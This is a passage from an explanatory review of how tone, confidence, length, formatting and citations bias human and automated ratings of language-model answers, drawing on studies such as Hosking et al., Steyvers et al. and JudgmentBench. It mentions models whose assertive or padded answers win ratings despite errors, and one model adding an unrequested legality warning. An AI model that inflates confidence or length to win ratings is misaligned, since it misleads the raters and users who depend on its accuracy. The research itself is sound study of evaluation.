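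If fluency raises a rater's confidence in two answers by the same amount, the effect cancels out in a pairwise comparison but not in an absolute rating. A rater who judges each answer as accurate or inaccurate could label too many as accurate, even if the same rater's comparisons would show no bias towards fluent text. An evaluation that seems to rank models correctly could therefore still overestimate how accurate they all are.

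Grammatical answers can still differ in organisation and vocabulary. *Lost in Translation* used an automated judge to score these qualities in responses, and found that models tended to mirror the user's writing. People whose prompts were less organised, or used a narrower range of words, got responses with the same qualities. In a pairwise comparison, both answers respond to the same prompt, so much of this effect may cancel. It doesn't cancel when raters score single answers to prompts from many users. A model could then get lower accuracy scores on some users' questions because its answers are less polished, even if they are just as accurate.

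## Confident tone

Two equally fluent answers can differ in assertiveness, which is how confidently a response states its claims, whether or not they are true. One might give the year a bridge opened as 1932, and the other as "probably the early 1930s". The hedged answer is less likely to be wrong because it claims less, but a rater may judge it less reliable.

### The confidence heuristic

People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, and often it is one. Bangor University's *Five ways to tell if someone is an expert, or just confident* (2022), by a researcher who studies how people express expertise, notes that the way people talk reflects what they know. But it is easy to sound certain without any expertise, and people who believe something false can state it with complete conviction. Experts may also know exactly what they can't be sure of.

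*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) tested whether people still prefer a confident source when the confidence is unjustified. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisors who had judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, meaning the stated chances roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor, and Wake Forest University, where Stone worked, reported that two thirds would rather have hired that one.

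In the third experiment, students mistakenly let an advisor's confidence affect how many correct predictions they thought the advisor had made. Suppose that six out of ten stocks rise. An advisor who gives every stock a 60% chance of rising is well calibrated, and one who gives every stock a 90% chance is overconfident, but both predict that all ten will rise and are right about the same six. Price and Stone attribute the students' error to the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident advisor is right more often and knows more.

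It isn't clear whether careful thinkers are less drawn to confident advisors. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students who enjoy effortful thinking preferred the overconfident advisor more strongly. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, though not when the situation was highly certain. Enjoying effortful thinking and thinking reflectively are different traits, so both results could be right.

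### When errors come to light

The heuristic weakens when people learn that a confident source was wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, gave college students testimony about a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society, students at first found a confident witness more credible than an unconfident one, but this reversed after they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day.

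This reversal can be reasonable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all witnesses are well calibrated: they are right 95% of the time when they sound sure and 60% of the time when they sound unsure. The other half are bluffers, who are right 60% of the time however they sound. To a listener, a confident claim then has a 78% chance of being true. If it turns out to be false, the witness is probably a bluffer, because bluffers make such errors eight times as often (40% against 5%). The chance that the witness is well calibrated falls from 50% to 11%, and the chance that their next confident claim is true falls to 64%. If the witness had sounded unsure about the mistaken point, the error wouldn't distinguish the two types, and the chance for the next confident claim would still be 78%.

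MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reached a similar conclusion from experiments in which people chose between two opposing witnesses. They argue that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy when they have no other information, and stop relying on it once they can see how well a source's confidence matches its accuracy.

Raters often have little besides a response's confident tone to judge its accuracy by. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) report in *Cheap talk and credibility* that people return to the confidence heuristic when feedback about an advisor's accuracy is unavailable or costly. Someone who rates answers about tax law may be unable to check them, or may lose money by taking the time. A rater who catches a confident error can't easily use it to judge the next response if that response comes from a different, unnamed model.

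### Ten types of error

The main experiment on tone in ratings of AI outputs is in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). It used models that are long out of date, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The way people judge text may have changed less.

The researchers first examined what an overall score measures. They collected 900 texts, most written by four language models and the rest by people, in response to requests for summaries of news articles, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers scored the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked which of ten types of error each text contained, including factual errors, contradictions, repetition, harmful content and refusals of reasonable requests.

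The researchers then predicted the overall scores from the errors:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{10} \beta_k e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is 1 if the text contains error type $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\beta_k$ is the number of points the error takes off the rating. The weights come from a lasso regression, which sets weak weights to exactly zero. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the user's request lowered them much less.

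Crowdworkers were instructed to imagine how happy they would be with each response, so a heavy penalty for refusals is not in itself a mistake. The small penalty for factual errors is harder to interpret. Crowdworkers may have noticed the errors and cared little about them, or they may have missed them. The error labels may also be wrong, since they too came from crowdworkers, who agreed less about factual errors than about any other type. If many texts with factual errors are labeled "no error", the two groups of texts look more alike than they are, and the regression underestimates how much an error lowers the rating. The second part of the study suggests this was a serious problem.

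Hosking and colleagues also planted responses that the same model had written to a different request. Crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. They correctly marked the planted responses as less relevant, but also marked them as containing more factual errors and contradictions, even though they had instructions to judge each type of error separately and to judge facts regardless of the request.

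Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of a response and, if it is bad, expect it to contain errors. But crowdworkers may have had a good reason for reporting factual errors. If the request is for a description of a lamp and the response describes a kettle that holds 1.7 litres, a crowdworker could reasonably mark the capacity as false because it isn't true of the lamp. This doesn't explain the contradictions they reported, since whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request.

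Checking for errors also affected overall scores. When crowdworkers scored a response just after checking it for errors, their scores followed the errors more closely than those from people who hadn't seen the list of errors.

### Cautious and assertive answers

In the second part, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to vary the style of their responses. One asked for a cautious, uncertain answer, as if from someone unfamiliar with the topic, and another for an authoritative, persuasive answer, as if from someone very knowledgeable. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Five models, this time including Llama 2 13B Chat, produced 1,500 responses with and without these instructions. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the responses' quality, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they were.

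Telling a model to sound knowledgeable might also change its accuracy, so the three researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves and used their labels as the reference. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, that the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as containing a factual error. The last column divides the crowdworkers' share by the researchers'.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Ratio |
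|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.20 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 0.24 |

Crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers in every row, and the gap was largest for assertive responses. By their labels, assertive responses were the most accurate of the three tones and cautious ones the least. The researchers' labels gave the opposite order, so an evaluator who relied on the crowdworkers would have picked the wrong tone as the more truthful.

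Hosking (2024) concludes in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training* that complex language, unlike a confident tone, doesn't seem to bias crowdworkers. They found about as many factual errors in simple responses as in complex ones.

The figures for tone come from few responses. The researchers' percentages match counts of 6 errors in 48 cautious responses, 12 in 59 with no style instruction, and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Crowdworkers reported errors at a lower rate than the researchers, by about 5 percentage points for cautious responses, 16 for those with no style instruction, and 22 for assertive ones. The 17-point difference between cautious and assertive responses has a standard error of about 8 points on a rough calculation, so it is probably not chance. The 6-point difference between assertive responses and those with no style instruction could easily be chance. The study's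 evidence that caution makes people more suspicious is therefore stronger than its evidence that extra assertiveness makes them less suspicious.

### Problems with the design

The researchers knew what they expected to find and could see the tone of each response as they checked it. Hosking explains that they checked carefully because they had a stake in the study. That makes them more thorough than crowdworkers, but they could still have looked harder for errors in assertive responses. However, only part of the finding depends on their labels. Crowdworkers marked fewer errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones, and the researchers' labels are needed only to tell whether the crowdworkers were right to do so.

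A more serious problem is that the hidden instructions changed the content of the responses as well as their tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong. When the researchers asked one model how to make sloe gin, its cautious version disclaimed much knowledge of the drink and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. An assertive response with ten claims takes longer to check than a cautious one with three, so a hurried crowdworker would miss more of its errors even if tone had no effect.

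The crowdworkers were probably hurried. The instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of responses. Median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical crowdworker spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the request and both responses, and check each response for several types of error. They could have found the truth but had little time to do so, which fits Sah and colleagues' description of feedback that takes effort to get.

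Crowdworkers often missed repetition, which suggests that inability to check facts isn't the whole explanation. They marked 1.2% of assertive responses as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. For cautious responses, the figures were 2.3% and 4.2%. Noticing repetition requires no outside knowledge, so crowdworkers may have read assertive responses less critically. They may also have skimmed them because they were longer.

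The study also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality scores. Part of this link comes from the wording of the task, which asked the crowdworkers rating assertiveness to judge how "assertive and persuasive" a response was. People are likely to find a good answer more persuasive than a bad one. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which causes which, since good responses may seem assertive to people. Cautious instructions also raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and crowdworkers had good reason to dislike refusals of reasonable requests.

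Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, came across as more assertive than Command 52B at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that training on human preferences raises assertiveness faster than quality. But the two models differed in many other ways, and Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, using a different method. One of the paper's examples also doesn't fit the pattern, because Llama 2, with no instruction about style, answered the question about sloe gin with a warning that making it at home might be illegal.

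Fewer than 1% of the texts in the first part contained harmful content, so the researchers left harm out of the second part. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence on whether an assertive tone makes raters miss harmful content, as it seems to make them miss factual errors.

### The calibration gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely people's confidence in an answer matches its accuracy, and compared this with the model's own confidence. UC Irvine (2025) announced the study when *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it.

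A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these often reflect how likely each answer is to be correct, but users normally see only the text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o mini whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". In the first set of experiments, 122 people read the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

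The researchers scored confidence in two ways. Calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of 60 answers, of which 55% are right, and 60% confident in each of another 40, of which 50% are right. The calibration error is (0.6 × 0.35) + (0.4 × 0.10) = 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

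The other measure, discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Model and questions | Discrimination by the model | Discrimination by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

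People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their calibration error was larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, most of that error was overconfidence. People who thought they knew a subject well did no better, and in the experiments with GPT-3.5 their calibration error was about 29 points, the same as everyone else's.

The choice of questions could explain some of the overconfidence. The researchers selected questions so that the models' confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high. This meant including many hard ones, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected a model to do as well as it does on easier questions would seem overconfident here. That expectation can't explain the poor discrimination, because adding the same amount of trust to every answer doesn't change how a person ranks them.

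### Expressions of uncertainty

In a second set of experiments, 179 people read model explanations that expressed certainty about the answer as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The explanations came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest contained only the answer and the phrase about certainty. The shortest versions separate tone from content better than Hosking and colleagues' instructions did, because almost nothing but the tone can vary.

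Participants were least confident in answers that included "not sure" and most confident in answers that included "sure", whichever model had written the explanation. Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling them apart (discrimination) was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the confidence phrase and the answer.

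The researchers had spread the phrases evenly across the questions, so "sure" was no more common with right answers than with wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio in the earlier formula was about 1, so it deserved no weight. Participants couldn't have known this, and in ordinary conversation "I'm not sure" is worth taking seriously. The experiment therefore shows how strongly such phrases affect people's confidence, but it doesn't show that people are foolish to respond to them.

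Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the phrases reflected the model's confidence. They kept only the judgments in which the two matched, such as "not sure" with a low probability. In these judgments, people's calibration and discrimination were both better than with the default explanations. This is a simulation, because no participant used a model that always matched its words to its confidence. People might respond to such a model differently once they had learned to trust its phrases.

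In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves after reading the model's explanation. Matching the phrases to the model's confidence improved their judgments of the model but did not make their own answers more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know which answer to choose instead. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. A rater who only has to label answers as right or wrong has an easier task, so accurate expressions of doubt could help raters more than they helped these participants.

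It is still unclear why the default explanations sounded more confident than the models' probabilities warranted, but Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses. Raters may prefer detailed, convincing explanations, so training on their choices produces more of them. Or a model that has already committed to an answer may continue with text that supports it.

The first hypothesis fits Movva and colleagues' finding that Arena voters tended to reject cautious, noncommittal responses. If it is right, training on ratings could undo the benefit of honest phrasing. Suppose a model attaches "sure" to 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If raters reward the word whether or not the answer is right, training will make it more common in both groups, and the ratio will fall towards 1. If the second hypothesis is right, the problem would remain even if raters had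 no liking for confidence.

### When tone is informative

Tone can also help people who lack the knowledge to check a claim. UK AISI assumes that non-experts can judge how trustworthy an expert's message is from surface features such as tone, confidence or crispness. It lists as an open question whether similar signals exist for AI models in expert fields, and suggests that tools for examining a model's internal workings might help find them.

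Eyewitness research gives some support to this view of human confidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that a witness's first identification of a suspect is surprisingly accurate if the witness is highly confident and the police test the witness properly. An equally confident identification is much less reliable if the line-up is unfair.

Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, tested whether people can judge a writer's knowledge from a few words. One hundred people took quizzes on subjects such as basketball and classic rock, and wrote short descriptions of related pictures. Another 160 people compared descriptions from two writers at a time and guessed which writer had done better on the quiz. They were right 65% of the time after one description from each writer and 74% after twelve. They did well, since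 even someone who knew both writers' scores on half of the quiz could predict the winner on the other half only 79% of the time.

Specific details, such as the name of a person in the picture, were a useful sign of a writer's knowledge, while confidence was not. Writers who scored above 90% on the quiz gave about three times as many specific details as those who scored below 50%. Length was also a poor guide.

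Readers who knew little about the subject took false details, too, as a sign that the writer was knowledgeable. In Bower and colleagues' regressions, each extra false detail lowered the odds that its writer was the more knowledgeable one by about 4%. Yet for a reader who got half of the quiz questions right, it raised the odds of choosing that writer by about 15%. For a reader who got 90% right, it made almost no difference to the choice. Steyvers and colleagues found no benefit from expertise, but they relied on people's own estimates of what they knew, while Bower and colleagues used a test.

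Detail worked as a clue partly because only about 14% of the specific statements were false. People who don't recognise a basketball player rarely invent a name, especially when the instructions say they can describe the picture in general terms instead. A language model can produce plausible names and dates whether or not they are correct, and Bower and colleagues warn that fluency and detail are likely to mislead people judging such text.

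Raters should trust a model's tone only if the model sounds more confident when it is right. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that the three models they tested sounded only slightly more confident when they were right, if at all. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the models' default explanations could barely tell which answers were right.

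## Length, formatting and citations

Raters can see how long a response is before they read it, so length is an intense feature in Tversky's sense. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers scored long answers with major errors above short correct ones. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them spot wrong answers. But these results don't show that preferring long answers is generally a mistake. An answer that lists four of a drug's side effects is longer and more useful than one that lists two.

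### Separating length from content

Suppose raters compare a better answer with a worse one, and the better one is also longer. Let $Q$ be the number of percentage points by which its content raises its share of the votes above 50%, and $L$ the number of points by which its length does. The share of raters who choose it is then

$$p = 50 + Q + L$$

If 70% of raters choose a longer response that also differs in content, the 20 points above an even split could come entirely from content, entirely from length, or from both. Collecting more votes on similar pairs measures the combined effect more precisely but doesn't show how much each contributes. To find that out, researchers need comparisons in which length and content don't vary together.

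| Design | What raters compare | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | An answer and a longer version with no new content | 50 + $L$ choose the longer one |
| Matched lengths | A better and a worse answer of equal length | 50 + $Q$ choose the better one |
| Reversed lengths | A better answer and a longer, worse one | 50 + $Q$ − $L$ choose the better one |

Each design has a weakness. Padding wastes the reader's time, so a rater may reject a padded answer because of the filler and still have some preference for longer answers. Matching lengths, as Wu and Aji did with their 100-word versions, may remove the details that made one answer better. A model told to write a longer bad answer may add something useful to it.

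### Lawyers, rubrics and comparisons

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers in the United States, with a median of 10 years' experience, to judge legal work by the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The 30 tasks came from a private collection by Harvey, a legal AI company, and included revising an indemnification clause and charting the harms alleged in a deposition.

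Legal work of this kind has no answer key, so the researchers deliberately varied the quality of the outputs. They told the model to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities, such as precision, completeness and depth of analysis. For each task, it wrote 50 versions at each level. An automated judge preferred excellent outputs to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good ones to intermediate ones in 67. Other methods could have produced clearer differences, but the researchers didn't want the comparisons to be too easy.

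For each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and judged them either with a rubric or by comparison, alternating between the two methods from one task to the next. With a rubric, the lawyer scored each output against a checklist that legal experts had written for the task. The checklists had 2 to 26 criteria, and some of them took points away for faults such as invented material. In the comparison method, the lawyer picked the better output in each of the three possible pairs.

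| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,530 choices | 1,539 scores |
| How often the higher level won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation after pooling | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Comparisons matched the intended order 12.7 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6) and took less than half the time. The rank correlation measures how closely the pooled judgments on each task matched the intended order of the three levels, where 1 is a perfect match. It can be high even though individual lawyers often disagreed with that order, because it pools their judgments. On average, about 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels. If each independently favours the higher level 67% of the time, the majority will favour it about 93% of the time.

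But pooling does the same for a shared bias, and the excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-level output was also longer. The lawyers' 66.9% could therefore reflect their ability to recognize quality or a preference for longer outputs. Similarly, the low figure for rubrics could mean that they failed to capture real differences in quality or that they kept length from influencing the scores.

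The lawyers didn't choose by length alone, or they would have picked the higher level almost every time. The size of the difference in length didn't matter much either, as they chose the higher level 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps (3 to 337 words) and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). Yang and colleagues note that this would fit judges who respond more to which output is longer than to how much longer it is.

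### Reversing which output is longer

To learn more, the researchers invited lawyers back to judge some of their earlier pairs again, with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent output and had the model rewrite the weaker one to a target of

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

words, where $w_E$ is the length of the excellent output and $w_B$ the original length of the weaker one. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the intermediate one 600, the new intermediate output would have about 1,400. It was 400 words shorter before and is now 400 words longer. The instructions about quality stayed the same.

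Twelve lawyers made 300 of these new judgments. The table compares them with the same lawyers' original choices.

| | Excellent against intermediate (180) | Excellent against good (120) | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose excellent when it was longer | 74.4% | 64.2% | 70.3% |
| Chose excellent when it was shorter | 42.8% | 45.0% | 43.7% |
| Points associated with length ($L$) | 15.8 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
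| Remaining points ($Q$) | 8.6 | 4.6 | 7.0 |

Overall, the excellent output's share fell by 26.7 points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1), and the lawyers now chose the weaker output more often. To divide the original lead, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes:

$$70.3 = 50 + Q + L, \qquad 43.7 = 50 + Q - L$$

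Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $2L = 26.6$, so $L$ is 13.3 points. Adding them gives a $Q$ of 7.0, so the lawyers would choose the excellent output 57% of the time if the two outputs were equally long. About 66% of the original 20.3-point lead is associated with length.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for $L$ runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points and the interval for $Q$ from 0.7 to 13.2, so length could account for 44% to 94% of the lead. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the calculation allows for differences between lawyers but not for possible similarities between judgments on the same task.

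The division also assumes that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it. Without that assumption, the data determine only the sum of the two effects. The experiment can't rule out, for example, that being longer helped the excellent output by only 5 points, in which case content would account for the other 15.3 and being shorter would have hurt it by 21.6.

A larger worry is that the longer rewrites may have had better content. A lawyer looking for possible objections to a subpoena may prefer seven to four, and a model told to write twice as much may supply the extra three. Suppose the added text improved the weaker output's content by 10 points. The second equation then becomes $43.7 = 50 + (Q - 10) - L$, which gives a $Q$ of 12.0 and an $L$ of 8.3, so most of the original lead would come from content. Yang and colleagues say that their estimate does not separate length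 bias from substance, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting may change more than length.

The rubric scores suggest that the extra words added little of what lawyers look for. The researchers examined 84 criteria from five rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six intended qualities, most often completeness. When they compared excellent and intermediate outputs on individual criteria, the excellent ones, which were twice as long, got more points 14.1% of the time, fewer points 10.5% of the time and the same number otherwise. This makes a preference for the longer outputs harder to justify, although a checklist may not capture deeper analysis of a point that both outputs mention.

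Results by seniority are just as ambiguous. In the original comparisons, lawyers with four to seven years' experience chose the higher level 74.3% of the time, while those with at least 20 years chose it 55.7% of the time. The most experienced lawyers were either the worst judges, if the longer outputs were better, or the least swayed by length, if those outputs were mostly padded. The senior group had only seven lawyers, and the researchers don't report results for the reversed pairs by seniority.

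The study shows that comparisons and rubrics can give very different results even with the same pool of experts and the same tasks. But most of the comparisons' apparent success may depend on length, so the study doesn't establish that they measure quality better than rubrics. Rubrics have the advantage of recording which criteria an output failed, which helps anyone checking an evaluation.

### Rewritten answers to everyday questions

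Lawyers may value length more than other people do, because thoroughness is part of their job. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied answers to everyday questions, using a design close to padding. The language model GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to be longer with instructions to change nothing else, and then rewrote the long version to be shorter. Raters compared the two rewrites without seeing the original, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

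The researchers made similar pairs for three other features: structure (such as lists), jargon, and sycophancy, meaning language that validates the user's opinion. They collected ratings on 100 pairs per feature through Prolific. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers also tested four reward models.

| Feature | Raters preferred the version with more of it | Reward models preferred it |
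|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Structure | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less often than raters |

The raters mostly rejected the longer answers. The percentage for length means that the longer answer won in 30 of the 89 pairs in which a majority picked one response, which is too few to be chance. However, the paper's agreement figures imply that all three raters agreed in only 14 of the 89 pairs, whereas random picks would have been unanimous in about 22. The overall dislike of padding is therefore a poor guide to how any one person will judge a given answer.

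The rewriting also changed more than the number of words. In the paper's example about the benefits of exercise, the short version mentions heart health, muscles and stress. The longer one adds types of exercise, a recommended 30 minutes a day and phrases such as "muscular fortification". A rater who rejected the longer version might have disliked its pompous wording. This would fit the raters' strong dislike of jargon in this study and Oppenheimer's experiments, in which needlessly long words lowered readers' opinion of the writer.

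The researchers compared answers rewritten to add jargon with ordinary ones. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from a public training dataset, when only one response contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the rewritten answers. A likely reason is that ordinary responses with jargon often have other qualities people want, such as detail, or answer a technical question that calls for it. A developer who saw only the training data might conclude that people like jargon, although most raters rejected it when it was added to an otherwise similar answer.

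Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that such differences may also arise because a feature is more salient when it is the only thing that distinguishes two responses. Goldstone and colleagues found something similar with shapes and faces. If this is true of text, experiments that isolate a feature can exaggerate its effect. A rater may reject the longer of two answers when both contain the same facts, but hardly notice its length when the facts differ.

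The result for structure is less surprising, since Movva and colleagues also found that raters preferred headings and lists on Arena, and lists over prose in Community Alignment. It is also harder to check, because the paper's appendix gives the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but it means readers can't tell how the researchers made the less structured versions.

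Favoring lists isn't necessarily a bias. Lists can make steps easier to follow, and the raters were choosing the response they preferred rather than the one they thought more accurate.

### Human and automated preferences for length

The reward models in that experiment favoured padding much more than people did, and automated judges sometimes show the same pattern. In *PrimeApe* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 15 experienced annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, and 12 automated judges compared the same pairs. The annotators favoured the longer response 60.2% of the time, while the automated judges favoured it 64.9% of the time.

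When judging overall quality, automated judges favoured the longer of two responses about as often as people did if the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 points more often if one response was at least twice as long as the other. The gap also depended on the question. It was 6.5 points when they were asked which response sounded more natural, and only 1.4 points when they were asked which was more relevant.

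The annotators' 60.2% and the Prolific raters' 33.7% may differ because the pairs they judged were very different. The *PrimeApe* responses came from different models, so the longer one could also contain more information. Bharadwaj and colleagues' longer responses were rewrites meant to add only words. The figures fit the idea that people like longer answers mainly for what usually comes with the length, such as more information. The raters, questions and instructions also differed, so the comparison can't prove it.

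The human figure from *PrimeApe* also reflects the habits of a few people. Only one annotator labelled each pair, a second person reviewed the work, and 15 people covered seven languages. When asked which response sounded more natural, annotators declared a tie in 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French ones. A difference this large probably comes more from how each team understood the question than from the languages. In Hindi, annotators favoured longer responses especially often, and slightly more often than the automated judges did.

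Yang and colleagues also tested automated judges on the legal outputs. GPT-5.4 chose the higher level 59.9% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers, 85.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Since the higher level was nearly always longer, the two Claude models must have chosen the longer output far more often than the lawyers did. They may have been better at recognising the intended quality, which another Claude model had produced. The researchers report the test with reversed lengths only for lawyers, so it doesn't show whether the Claude models were responding to quality or length.

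*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) comes closer to separating the two explanations for automated judges by testing both padded and shortened answers. In 50 pairs, a model expanded a short answer without adding facts, so a judge should call a tie or prefer the shorter version. In another 25, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. A judge that favours length itself would choose the longer answer in both sets, while one that assesses content would do so only in the second.

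All five automated judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, but they differed on the padded pairs. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. These are older models, and newer ones from the same companies may score differently.

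In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the answer that was supposed to be expanded was shorter than the original. Soumik corrected the score to count which answer was longer, but in those 16 pairs that was the original, so choosing it didn't show a preference for padding. No human raters judged either set of length pairs, so the study can't show whether people would have done better.

### Human and automated preferences for formatting

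Soumik did collect some human ratings of formatting. The same test set included pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold type. Two people and the five automated judges chose between the versions in 30 of these pairs.

| Rater or automated judge | Chose markdown |
|---|---|
| First person | 63% |
| Second person | 50% |
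| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |

The two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, and Soumik concludes that the much higher rates of four automated judges show a bias that people don't share. This human baseline is very weak evidence. One of the two people was Soumik, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A third volunteer picked "Response 1" every time, and Soumik excluded those answers. The margin of error on the 57% is about 13 points, so the Gemini models' rates are clearly higher than the human rate, but Llama's is not.

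People's average preference is also an odd standard for judging bias, since markdown may make some answers easier to read and others harder. Across all the formatting pairs, the automated judges generally preferred markdown more for mathematics and factual questions than for creative writing, which suggests that some of them were responding partly to how well it suited the text.

The near-even split between Soumik's two raters conflicts with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that raters favored structured answers about as much as reward models did. Bharadwaj and colleagues' study is better evidence of what people prefer, because it had far more raters and pairs and agrees with the patterns in Movva and colleagues' much larger datasets. It remains unclear whether automated judges generally favor formatting more than people do.

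### Citations

Citations are partly formatting, since they make an answer look well researched, but they also let raters check its claims. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from models that search the web and cite the pages they find. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims.

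As with length, voters may have liked an answer with more citations because it also made more claims, ran longer or drew on a better search. Researchers could test the effect of citations more directly with a version of the padding design, adding irrelevant citations to an answer without changing its text and checking whether raters trust it more.

A rater can count citations at a glance but has to open a page to find out whether it supports the claim. Checking even one page can be more informative than counting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accurate and inaccurate answers have equally many citations, but a randomly chosen citation supports its claim 90% of the time in accurate answers and 50% of the time in inaccurate ones. Counting citations then doesn't help the rater judge accuracy. If the rater starts at even odds and opens one cited page that doesn't support the claim, the chance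 that the answer is accurate falls to 17%, because an unsupportive page is five times as likely in an inaccurate answer. If the page does support the claim, the chance rises to 64%.

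## Ratings of harmfulness and refusals

Wording may sway raters who judge whether responses are harmful, as it sways raters who check facts. Evaluators ask about safety in several ways, and what counts as a rating error depends on which question they ask.

### What safety raters judge

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings of conversations in which a person tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply: eight about harmful content, four about unfair bias, one about misinformation, one about political affiliation and two about policy violations, such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe", so that verdict could mean that the reply would help someone hurt people, or only that it praised a celebrity.

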